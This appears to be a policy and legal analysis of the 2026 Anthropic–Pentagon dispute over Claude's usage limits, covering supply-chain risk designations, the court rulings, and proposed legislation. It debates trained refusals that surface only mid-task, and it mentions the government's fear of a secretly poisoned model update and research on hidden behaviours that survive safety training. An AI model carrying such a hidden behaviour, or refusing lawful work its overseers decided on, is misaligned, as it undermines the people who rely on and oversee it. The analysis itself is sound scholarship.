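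OpenAI's technical controls may still be stronger than Anthropic's, since Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its policy on Claude Gov. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters and can verify that nobody crosses its red lines. If this is true, OpenAI can block a lawful request in the middle of an operation, which is closer to a veto than Anthropic's written limits were. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI not to do this, or the unpublished parts of the contract may prevent it.

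*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported in September that the military had wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had obtained the contract document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI replied that it had never agreed to such language and that the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. A Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI has not released the full contract, so outsiders cannot check whether it agreed to the language. Even a rejected draft would suggest that the Pentagon sometimes wanted changes to the model itself as well as to the written terms.

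OpenAI has since described its limits more broadly than the contract language it published. On July 8, the company said its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That statement omits an exception in the February clause.

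### Why a developer might refuse

The simplest argument is freedom of contract, under which the Pentagon and Anthropic can each reject the other's terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Whether the government may punish a company for refusing, or for talking about its refusal, is a separate legal question.

The freedom-of-contract argument is more persuasive when the customer has alternatives. Anthropic's complaint cited reports that Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified systems. A refusal by Anthropic therefore mattered more for classified work in early 2026 than Hegseth's remark about "many other vendors" implied. Anthropic's advantage would shrink as OpenAI and others moved onto the same networks.

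Another argument is that the developer knows its product. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. By this argument, a developer that knows its model is unfit for a particular use should say so, even if the military has a legal right to use it that way.

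But the Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic says it never tested Claude for autonomous warfare, so it has no results showing that the model fails and can say only that nobody has shown it to be safe for this use. The Pentagon could answer that it is an expert customer and will accept the risk after a clear warning. A warning is enough when the customer bears the harm, but a weapon's mistakes may kill civilians who never accepted the risk. This supports a developer's right to refuse, at least until someone has done the tests.

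The last argument is that staff may object to military work on grounds of conscience. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which Google was building software to detect and track vehicles in drone footage. They asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". Google decided not to renew the contract. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026), which quotes the letter, points out that people who joined a company to develop AI may not want to work on defense contracts.

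Anthropic's employees are in a different position because they joined a company that sells to the military. But the company told the California court that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A developer that breaks a promise to keep such limits may lose researchers it cannot easily replace. That is a good reason to keep the promise, but it doesn't show that the promise was wise, and the Pentagon has no duty to buy from a company because its staff are sincere.

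### Unelected executives and changeable policies

Hegseth objects that such limits let "unelected tech executives" decide what the military may do. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei's reply that his exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". By his account, Anthropic set two rules in advance and left operational decisions to the military.

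Michael gave a different account in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and it traced Michael's complaint to Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions. If the court is right, that offer hurt Anthropic's case, because someone at the company may need to approve an exception, whereas a flat ban requires no call.

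Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when speaking to another contractor. He did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

The California court had called the usage policy a purely contractual limit, but the D.C. Circuit took the Pentagon's worry more seriously. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but noted that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would do so again to block work the contract allowed.

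Both descriptions can be true, because one concerns the model's training and the other the written policy. Anthropic says Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse" than the civilian version, which implies that it still refuses some requests. Officials can read a written limit, argue about it and choose another supplier, but they may learn of a trained refusal only when the model turns down a request. The complaint about unaccountable executives is therefore stronger against undisclosed training than against the two limits Anthropic put in writing.

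Some human rights groups distrust both sides. In a statement about a brief in the California case (Abolitionist Law Center, 2026), Michael De Dora of the digital rights group Access Now said that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon "gets to define for themselves the safe or lawful use" of AI in targeting.

Companies can also change their policies when they like. After the Maven protests, Google promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for the military and then offered to drop all but two of its limits. Supporters of the limits therefore have to worry that a company will abandon them for a large enough contract, and the Pentagon fears that a supplier will add new ones during a war.

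A signed contract partly addresses both. If the limits are written into it, neither side can change them alone until the contract ends. This does not work if the contract merely refers to a policy that the company may update, and the limits would not automatically apply to the next contract.

Amodei's claim that the law has not caught up suggests that Anthropic's surveillance limit is a stopgap until Congress acts. But if Congress considered AI profiling of Americans and authorized it, Anthropic would presumably still refuse, because Amodei has also called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it would be relying on conscience alone and could no longer say that it was waiting for elected officials to decide.

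OpenAI favors a larger role for elected officials. It said in July that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses OpenAI meant.

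## What existing law lets the government demand, compel and punish

Under current law, the government may ask a developer to remove its guardrails and may buy from another company if the developer refuses. Neither side in the Anthropic litigation disputes this. They disagree about whether the government may also punish the refusal, and two federal courts have given different answers. In February, Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits, but he never tried to do so, and no court has therefore ruled on whether he could.

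### Asking for a term and declining to buy without it

The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private business, may decide whom it deals with and set the terms of its purchases. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Perkins* as support for the Pentagon's broad freedom to choose its contractors. Her preliminary injunction of March 26 blocked the measures against Anthropic but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to a competitor.

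Under the government's standard terms for commercial products, both parties must agree in writing to any change to a contract already in force. The government may end such a contract for its own convenience, but it cannot add "any lawful use" without the vendor's agreement. Hegseth's January order therefore depended on vendors' signatures wherever an existing contract used those terms.

The government's reason for ending a contract also matters. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler lost his contract after criticizing the county board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors against this kind of retaliation, although courts must also weigh the government's interests as a customer. The Court did not decide whether companies bidding for new work have the same protection. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, has applied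 the rule to a refusal to award contracts.

Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that the law had already settled the question against the government.

### Buying the surrender of a right

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it had no duty to offer. The Supreme Court has generally let the government restrict speech within a program it funds, but not speech outside that program. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it let the government forbid doctors to counsel patients about abortion within a federally funded family-planning program. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that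 groups receiving money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what the groups professed outside the funded work.

A term that lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose looks valid under these cases, because it describes what the Pentagon is buying. A demand that the developer also drop its limits for every other customer would reach well beyond the purchase, and the developer could challenge it if the limits count as speech. A clause forbidding the developer to criticize military AI in public would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

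Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause covers only the government's own use. GSA's proposed "unbiased AI" rule is closer to the limit of what the government can legally demand because it covers training. A company that sells one model to everybody might have to retrain it for all its customers in order to satisfy the government.

Whether a guardrail counts as speech probably depends on what form it takes. A usage policy mainly governs what the customer does. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that cut universities' funding if their law schools excluded military recruiters, partly because the law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech. A court could treat limits on a customer's conduct the same way.

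Developers have a better argument for training and filters, which shape what a model will write. The Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media companies engage in expression when they decide which posts to show. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a choice is still a person's expression if an AI system makes it. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

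Even if training a model is speech, that may not help a developer much in a sale to the government. A speechwriter has a right to choose her words, but a client can decline to pay for a speech it doesn't want. Her right would matter more if the government tried to force her to write a speech.

Lin held that Anthropic was speaking when it told the Pentagon and the public about its limits and the reasons for them, so she did not need to decide whether a guardrail is itself speech. She also left open Anthropic's claim of viewpoint discrimination. On her reasoning, a company that refused the same terms but said little would have a weaker First Amendment claim. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute in a brief supporting Anthropic.

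### Compelling supply

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the President require a company to accept a defense contract and put it ahead of other work. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to get its orders filled first. Willfully disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In 2023, President Biden used another part of the Act to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

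Hegseth could have tried to carry out his February threat by ordering either the existing Claude Gov with the two limits removed or a version that Anthropic had retrained to refuse less.

An order to delete the limits would be easier to defend, because the Pentagon was already using the model and Anthropic could have complied just by signing. But Anthropic had never sold Claude without those limits, so it could have argued that the Pentagon was ordering something the company did not sell.

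No court has settled whether the Act covers such a product. The Act lets the President impose contracts on anyone he finds "capable of their performance", which suggests that a company's abilities matter more than its current products. In March 2020 Trump used the Act to direct General Motors to make ventilators, which it did not sell. The order is a weak precedent, because GM was already working with a ventilator company and didn't fight it in court.

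The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act are more helpful to Anthropic. A supplier may reject a priority order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would probably answer that the phrase concerns prices and credit, and that Claude with fewer restrictions is the same product Anthropic already supplies. The Commerce Department can also direct a supplier to accept an order anyway, or it can rewrite the regulation.

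An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. Congress designed the priority power mainly to decide whose order a company fills first, and a court might doubt that it also lets the President force a company to redesign its product. Compelled retraining would also raise the free-speech question that matters little in an ordinary sale. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI used a different statute to demand that it write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the demand before an appeals court could rule.

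On this reading, the Act might apply to Claude Gov as it stood in February, but probably not to a new model built to refuse fewer requests. Trump made a vaguer threat on February 27, writing that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply, with civil and criminal consequences, if it did not help during the six-month phase-out. He cited no law, and Anthropic had already offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

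### Punishing refusal under Section 3252

The government usually bars an untrustworthy contractor through suspension or debarment, which includes notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic under two statutes for excluding suppliers that endanger government systems. The designation covered all of the company's affiliates, products and services, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

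| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Defense officials | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
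| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, but the agency may delay it in an urgent case |
| Less intrusive measures | The official must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Where to challenge it | Federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 also limits judicial review. If the government restricts disclosure of its determination, no federal court may review an action it takes "under such authority". Lawfare argued that this limit might protect only the decision to keep information secret. In the end the government filed its entire record on the public docket, and Lin reviewed the designation.

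Michael's four-page memorandum was the government's whole rationale. He argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms would give the company "an operational veto", and that this met the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin disagreed, concluding that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to leave if the Pentagon didn't like them.

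The government also changed its account of the danger. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It then argued that the company might secretly "poison" a later version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its argument rested only on its distrust of Anthropic.

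The worry about later versions has some basis, since Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that a model can carry a hidden behavior that standard safety training fails to remove. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the government gave Lin no evidence that those tests would miss such sabotage. The government also had no evidence that Anthropic had attempted or planned any.

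Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's case more persuasively than Michael did. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a strong reason for the Pentagon to replace Claude, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a potential saboteur, especially since Anthropic was willing to leave.

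Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped several required steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss alternatives, although the statute requires them to. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

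The timing suggested to Lin that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterward. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's memorandum was ready on Monday. Agencies had previously worked with Anthropic for years without recording any supply-chain concerns. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

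#### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect. It argued that a dispute over contract terms is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence.

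Lin relied largely on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote that the risk increased when the company began acting in a "hostile manner through the press". The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that signing the contract therefore would not have removed the supposed danger.

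Lin thought the government did not deserve the extra leeway that *Umbehr* gives it as a customer, because Hegseth had gone far beyond ending a contract when he told every military contractor to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. She wrote that the government would lose even with that leeway.

#### Notice and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment requires fair process before the government takes away a protected interest. Damage to reputation does not trigger that requirement by itself, but it can if the government also takes away a legal right. Lin found both in Anthropic's case, since officials had branded the company an adversary and ended its right to compete for federal work.

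Lin relied on *Hesai*, in which the D.C. Circuit had held nine days earlier that the Pentagon must usually give a company notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a "Chinese military company". Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought an earlier exchange could easily have cleared up Michael's mistake about Anthropic's access to installed models, and she found no emergency that justified skipping it.

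#### What Lin ordered

Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial ties. She also permanently barred the agencies that had acted on Trump's order from carrying it out. She reasoned that setting aside Hegseth's decisions alone would not have stopped agencies from following Trump's post. Anthropic estimated that without court relief it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. But Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

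Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that the judge entered final judgment with the ruling on August 27. She refused the government's request to suspend the injunction for a week because the government had complied with the preliminary injunction for five months without reporting any harm.

### Punishing refusal under FASCSA

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. The FASCSA designation therefore stayed in force while Lin's injunction blocked the designation under Section 3252.

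At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust in its supplier might be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25, they ruled for the Pentagon in an opinion by Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

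#### The meaning of "manipulate"

The case depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulates" in FASCSA's definition. Anthropic argued that a person who "manipulates" a product must have a bad motive, like a saboteur. The majority thought the word could simply mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". It read "deny", which comes later in the definition, as declining to allow something. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

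With those meanings, the definition is easy to satisfy, and it doesn't require deception or intent to harm the Pentagon. A developer controls a model's design when it trains the model. If the training makes the model refuse a task, the developer has declined to allow that use.

The majority has some support in the text. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and it wrote "any person" where Section 3252 has "an adversary". But Henderson read "manipulate" in light of "sabotage" and the other verbs around it, and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is certainly a risk once it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

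Henderson's reading fits the subject of the law better. A buyer can see an openly stated limit and turn the product down, so it hardly needs a special power to uncover hidden threats. The majority's reading is also broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off service over an unpaid bill. A later court could avoid that result by requiring that an exclusion be necessary for national security, but this panel deferred heavily to Hegseth on that question.

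#### Evidence, notice and speech

The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. The majority also cited refusals by the model and Anthropic's concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. The majority quickly rejected the argument that the Pentagon had other reasonable options.

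On the question of notice, the majority cited the Iran war, which began within days of the break with Anthropic, as a reason for urgency. It added that Anthropic eventually responded and did not change Hegseth's mind. This second point is troubling, because an official who has announced a final decision seldom changes it. The war is a better reason, although the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude.

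The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered serious consequences, but it found "no causal connection" between the two. In its view, Hegseth acted because the negotiations failed.

There is evidence for both accounts of Hegseth's motive. He threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to a contract term, which supports the majority. But by then Amodei had published an essay on the subject, and the press had covered the dispute for weeks. Trump's post also came before the deadline expired, and Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his reasons. It is hard to read Michael's memorandum and conclude that this conduct played no part in the designation, even if the Pentagon might have acted without it.

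### How both rulings can stand

Neither court has authority over the other. Lin could not set aside the FASCSA designation, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing her judgment. Their readings of the statutes might not conflict, since the D.C. Circuit noted that the two definitions use different words.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. The same officials designated the same company within the same week, but the courts disagreed about why. The courts were technically reviewing separate actions, and Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial ties, the measures that looked most like punishment. Even so, the Supreme Court or the full D.C. Circuit would have to settle the disagreement over motive.

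In the meantime, the Pentagon may use FASCSA to exclude Claude from its purchases. The agencies covered by Lin's injunction cannot drop Anthropic to carry out Trump's order, but they can still choose another vendor for their own lawful reasons. Hegseth's attempt to forbid all commercial dealings with Anthropic has no effect.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that military contractors with FASCSA clauses in their contracts may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report that use to the government and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. Subcontractors may have the same duties.

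A shipbuilder might use Claude to draft engineering documents for the Navy, screen job applicants and design ferries for a private customer. Drafting the Navy documents clearly counts as work on the contract, while designing the ferries does not. Screening applicants is harder to classify because some of them may end up working on the Navy's ships, and the law firm expects the treatment of such administrative uses to depend on the facts. A cautious company might stop using Claude altogether, which would give Hegseth much of what his unlawful ban was meant to achieve.

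### The request for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also said the panel had excused Hegseth's failure to follow the statute's notice rules, departed from the circuit's own due process decisions and ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

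On October 20, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials urged the court to take the case, as did a group of Catholic theologians. The former officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). They treat a supplier's independence as an advantage, which reverses the Pentagon's argument. Their argument is more relevant to whether the designation was wise than to what "manipulate" means.

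A Trump-aligned think tank urged the court on November 10 to leave the ruling alone, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government opposed rehearing in a November 18 filing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could affect any contractor whose product has limits.

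Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The petition for rehearing was pending when he wrote on November 20. Granting it would ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment, but the designation would remain in force unless the court suspended it.

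In the California case, the government appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The government does not appear to have appealed Lin's final judgment. The deadline, ordinarily 60 days, would have run out in late October.

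## Proposals to forbid contracts that strip safety restrictions

As of late November 2026, nobody in Congress appears to have introduced a bill that would stop an agency from asking a developer to remove its guardrails. Members have instead proposed protecting developers from punishment when they refuse, or setting conditions that a model must meet before the government buys it. Civil liberties groups and contractors have made their own proposals, mostly in comments on GSA's March draft clause.

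### Liccardo's amendment

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, made the most direct attempt. On March 2, three days after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he announced an amendment to the Defense Production Act. He said in his office's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026) that it would bar agencies from retaliating against vendors of high-risk technologies who limit their products' use "in ways to mitigate the risk to United States citizens". On March 4, the House Financial Services Committee, which was working on a renewal of the Act, rejected the amendment 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The vote followed party lines.

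In his speech to the committee, Liccardo conceded that the government has a right to ignore a vendor's guardrails and to choose another company (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon's Misguided AI Posture*, 2026). He objected only to punishing the vendor for seeking guardrails. His March 2 wording would clearly have covered Anthropic's surveillance limit. Whether it would have covered the weapons limit is less certain, because that limit mostly protects foreigners, although an unreliable weapon could also kill American troops.

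Republicans objected partly to the choice of bill. Warren Davidson of Ohio called the amendment "out of place" in a law that usually has support from both parties, and said Congress hadn't yet worked out what to do about AI. The chairman, French Hill, said the Act was for managing scarcity and worried about "undercutting all government authority". He added that defense purchases always involve uses that someone dislikes, and that this doesn't make the government's conduct retaliatory. His argument is a fair defense of ending a contract, which Liccardo had already accepted the Pentagon could do, but it doesn't answer Liccardo's complaint about blacklisting.

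Some Republicans were uneasy despite the party-line vote. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported that two senior Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Mitch McConnell, joined two Democrats in a private letter asking the Pentagon to extend its February deadline. Republican Representative Brian Mast said he wanted all of America's AI companies "in our toolbox", according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that represents Google, Nvidia and Amazon, also objected to a risk designation "in response to a procurement dispute".

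### Amendments to the defense bill

In June, Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to the annual defense bill that would require the Pentagon to notify a domestic supplier and let it respond when the department acts on a supply-chain risk. The House Armed Services Committee (2026) included the amendment in a package for its markup that month and summarized it as applying only to suppliers that hold a facility security clearance.

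Anthropic held one, so it would have qualified. It would have had a statutory right to the hearing that the California court said it should have received, and there it could have corrected Emil Michael's mistake about its access to installed models. But the Pentagon could still have designated the company after hearing from it.

Representative Valerie Foushee's amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would instead restrict funding. It would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI used for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would violate the Privacy Act or a Pentagon privacy directive. It would also bar spending on advanced AI that the defense secretary finds to pose an unacceptable risk to human control. Most of the surveillance limits repeat existing law, so they might not cover the purchased location records that worried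 Amodei. But the amendment would freeze the privacy directive as it stands on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not loosen that limit by rewriting its own policy.

Congress has already restricted one kind of government pressure on developers. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Section 6602 of last year's defense act bars the government from directing vendors to alter models for reasons of viewpoint. The section, which concerns the intelligence agencies, also requires them to write template contract terms that reduce their dependence on any one vendor. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes that agencies don't have to use those terms. The Pentagon could say that its demand to Anthropic had nothing to do with viewpoint, since it wanted permission for more uses and did not ask Claude to express different opinions.

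### What groups asked of GSA

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Protect Democracy Project filed joint comments on GSA's March draft. EFF calls governments' use of purchasing to pursue policy "time-honored and often appropriate". But it objected to GSA's policy, which would have made companies disable guardrails they considered necessary, and told the agency to start over.

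Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted GSA to write "commonsense guardrails" into federal contracts. He told MeriTalk that the draft offered "the worst of both worlds", because it would force some vendors to remove safeguards and scare responsible companies away from federal work.

Contractors made a narrower request. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* asked GSA to state that its ban on refusals did not cover "legal, security, and essential safety safeguards". The Coalition pointed out that all modern foundation models contain guardrails against harmful or illegal content, such as instructions for building weapons. If GSA counted these as "discretionary policies", it might be unable to buy any safe model now on the market. GSA removed the ban in June but added no rule protecting guardrails, so an agency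 can still ask for their removal in an individual order.

### Four ways to write the law

#### Banning the demand

If Congress had banned agencies from demanding that a vendor remove its guardrails, Hegseth's January 9 order and February ultimatum would have been unlawful. Anthropic could have kept both limits for as long as the Pentagon continued to buy Claude.

The effect of such a ban would depend largely on what counts as a demand. If the Pentagon could still prefer vendors that accept all lawful uses, every vendor would know to offer those terms, and the agreement with OpenAI could have gone ahead unchanged. But if the Pentagon had to disregard a vendor's limits altogether, it might have to award a contract to a company whose model it could not use for the job. Congress has the power to restrict the government's choice of suppliers that far, but no obvious reason to do so.

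#### Banning retaliation

A ban on retaliation would still have let the Pentagon drop Claude, but it would have stopped Hegseth from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk for keeping its limits, or from telling military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company.

Judge Lin reached much the same result under the First Amendment, but a statute might also have helped Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The majority there found that the designation resulted from the failed negotiations over Anthropic's two limits, and that finding would support a claim under a statute that protected the company's refusal to drop them.

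Congress would also have to change FASCSA or state that the new protection overrides it. Otherwise the Pentagon could keep describing the refusal as a security risk. The statute would also need a rule for decisions made with several motives, which are common among officials. Congress could borrow one from the law that protects contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. Under that law, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

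#### Protecting limits disclosed before signing

Congress could instead hold an agency to the limits it knew about when it signed a contract. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two exclusions when it began using Claude Gov, so under such a law it could not have treated them as a threat a year later. It could still have insisted on all lawful uses for GenAI.mil, because that would have been a new arrangement. The law would have to cover developers that sell through other contractors, as Anthropic did, or it would not apply to many of the Pentagon's purchases.

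Under the standard terms for commercial products, an agency already needs the vendor's agreement to change a contract, so the new protection would mainly shield vendors from punishment for refusing. It would also give developers a reason to disclose the refusals they train into a model. Those refusals worried the D.C. Circuit more than the written policy did.

Developers can't disclose everything, though. They can't list every prompt a model will refuse, and the Coalition told GSA that developers can't document the reasoning behind every output. A workable rule would probably require them to disclose the kinds of request a model refuses and the failures they know about.

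#### Requiring minimum guardrails

Congress could also decide which guardrails every purchased model must have. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a version of this for the military, in which an AI system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awarded a contract. The vendor would record the tests, known failures and appropriate uses on a standard "model card". ARI argues that this has to happen before the purchase because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is deployed.

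In July, U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would prohibit federal use of certain AI models. Judging by the title, he seems concerned about fake exploitative images, which have little to do with Anthropic's limits. On October 22, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which calls for guardrails in the defense bill.

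The effect on Anthropic would have depended on the list. If it had included both of Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon could not have avoided them by using OpenAI or xAI instead, and would have had little reason to press Anthropic to drop them. If Congress had adopted only testing standards like ARI's, the surveillance limit would have had no protection. Claude would probably have failed certification for autonomous weapons, since Anthropic had never tested it for them, but another company's model might have passed.

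### Hard cases

| Case | Ban on demanding removal | Ban on retaliation | Protection for disclosed limits | Minimum guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks malware analysis by military defenders | Agency may ask but not insist | Agency may insist or switch vendors | Filter stays if the vendor disclosed it | Depends on the list |
| A vendor forbids use in immigration enforcement | Rule stays if it counts as safety | Vendor avoids punishment if the rule counts as safety | Rule stays until the contract ends | No protection |
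| A developer builds a model solely for the government | Developer keeps control unless Congress exempts such models | Agency may insist or build another | Developer's disclosed limits stay | Model must meet the minimum |
| An emergency | Agency needs a waiver | Agency may switch vendors without a waiver | Agency needs a waiver | Agency needs a waiver |

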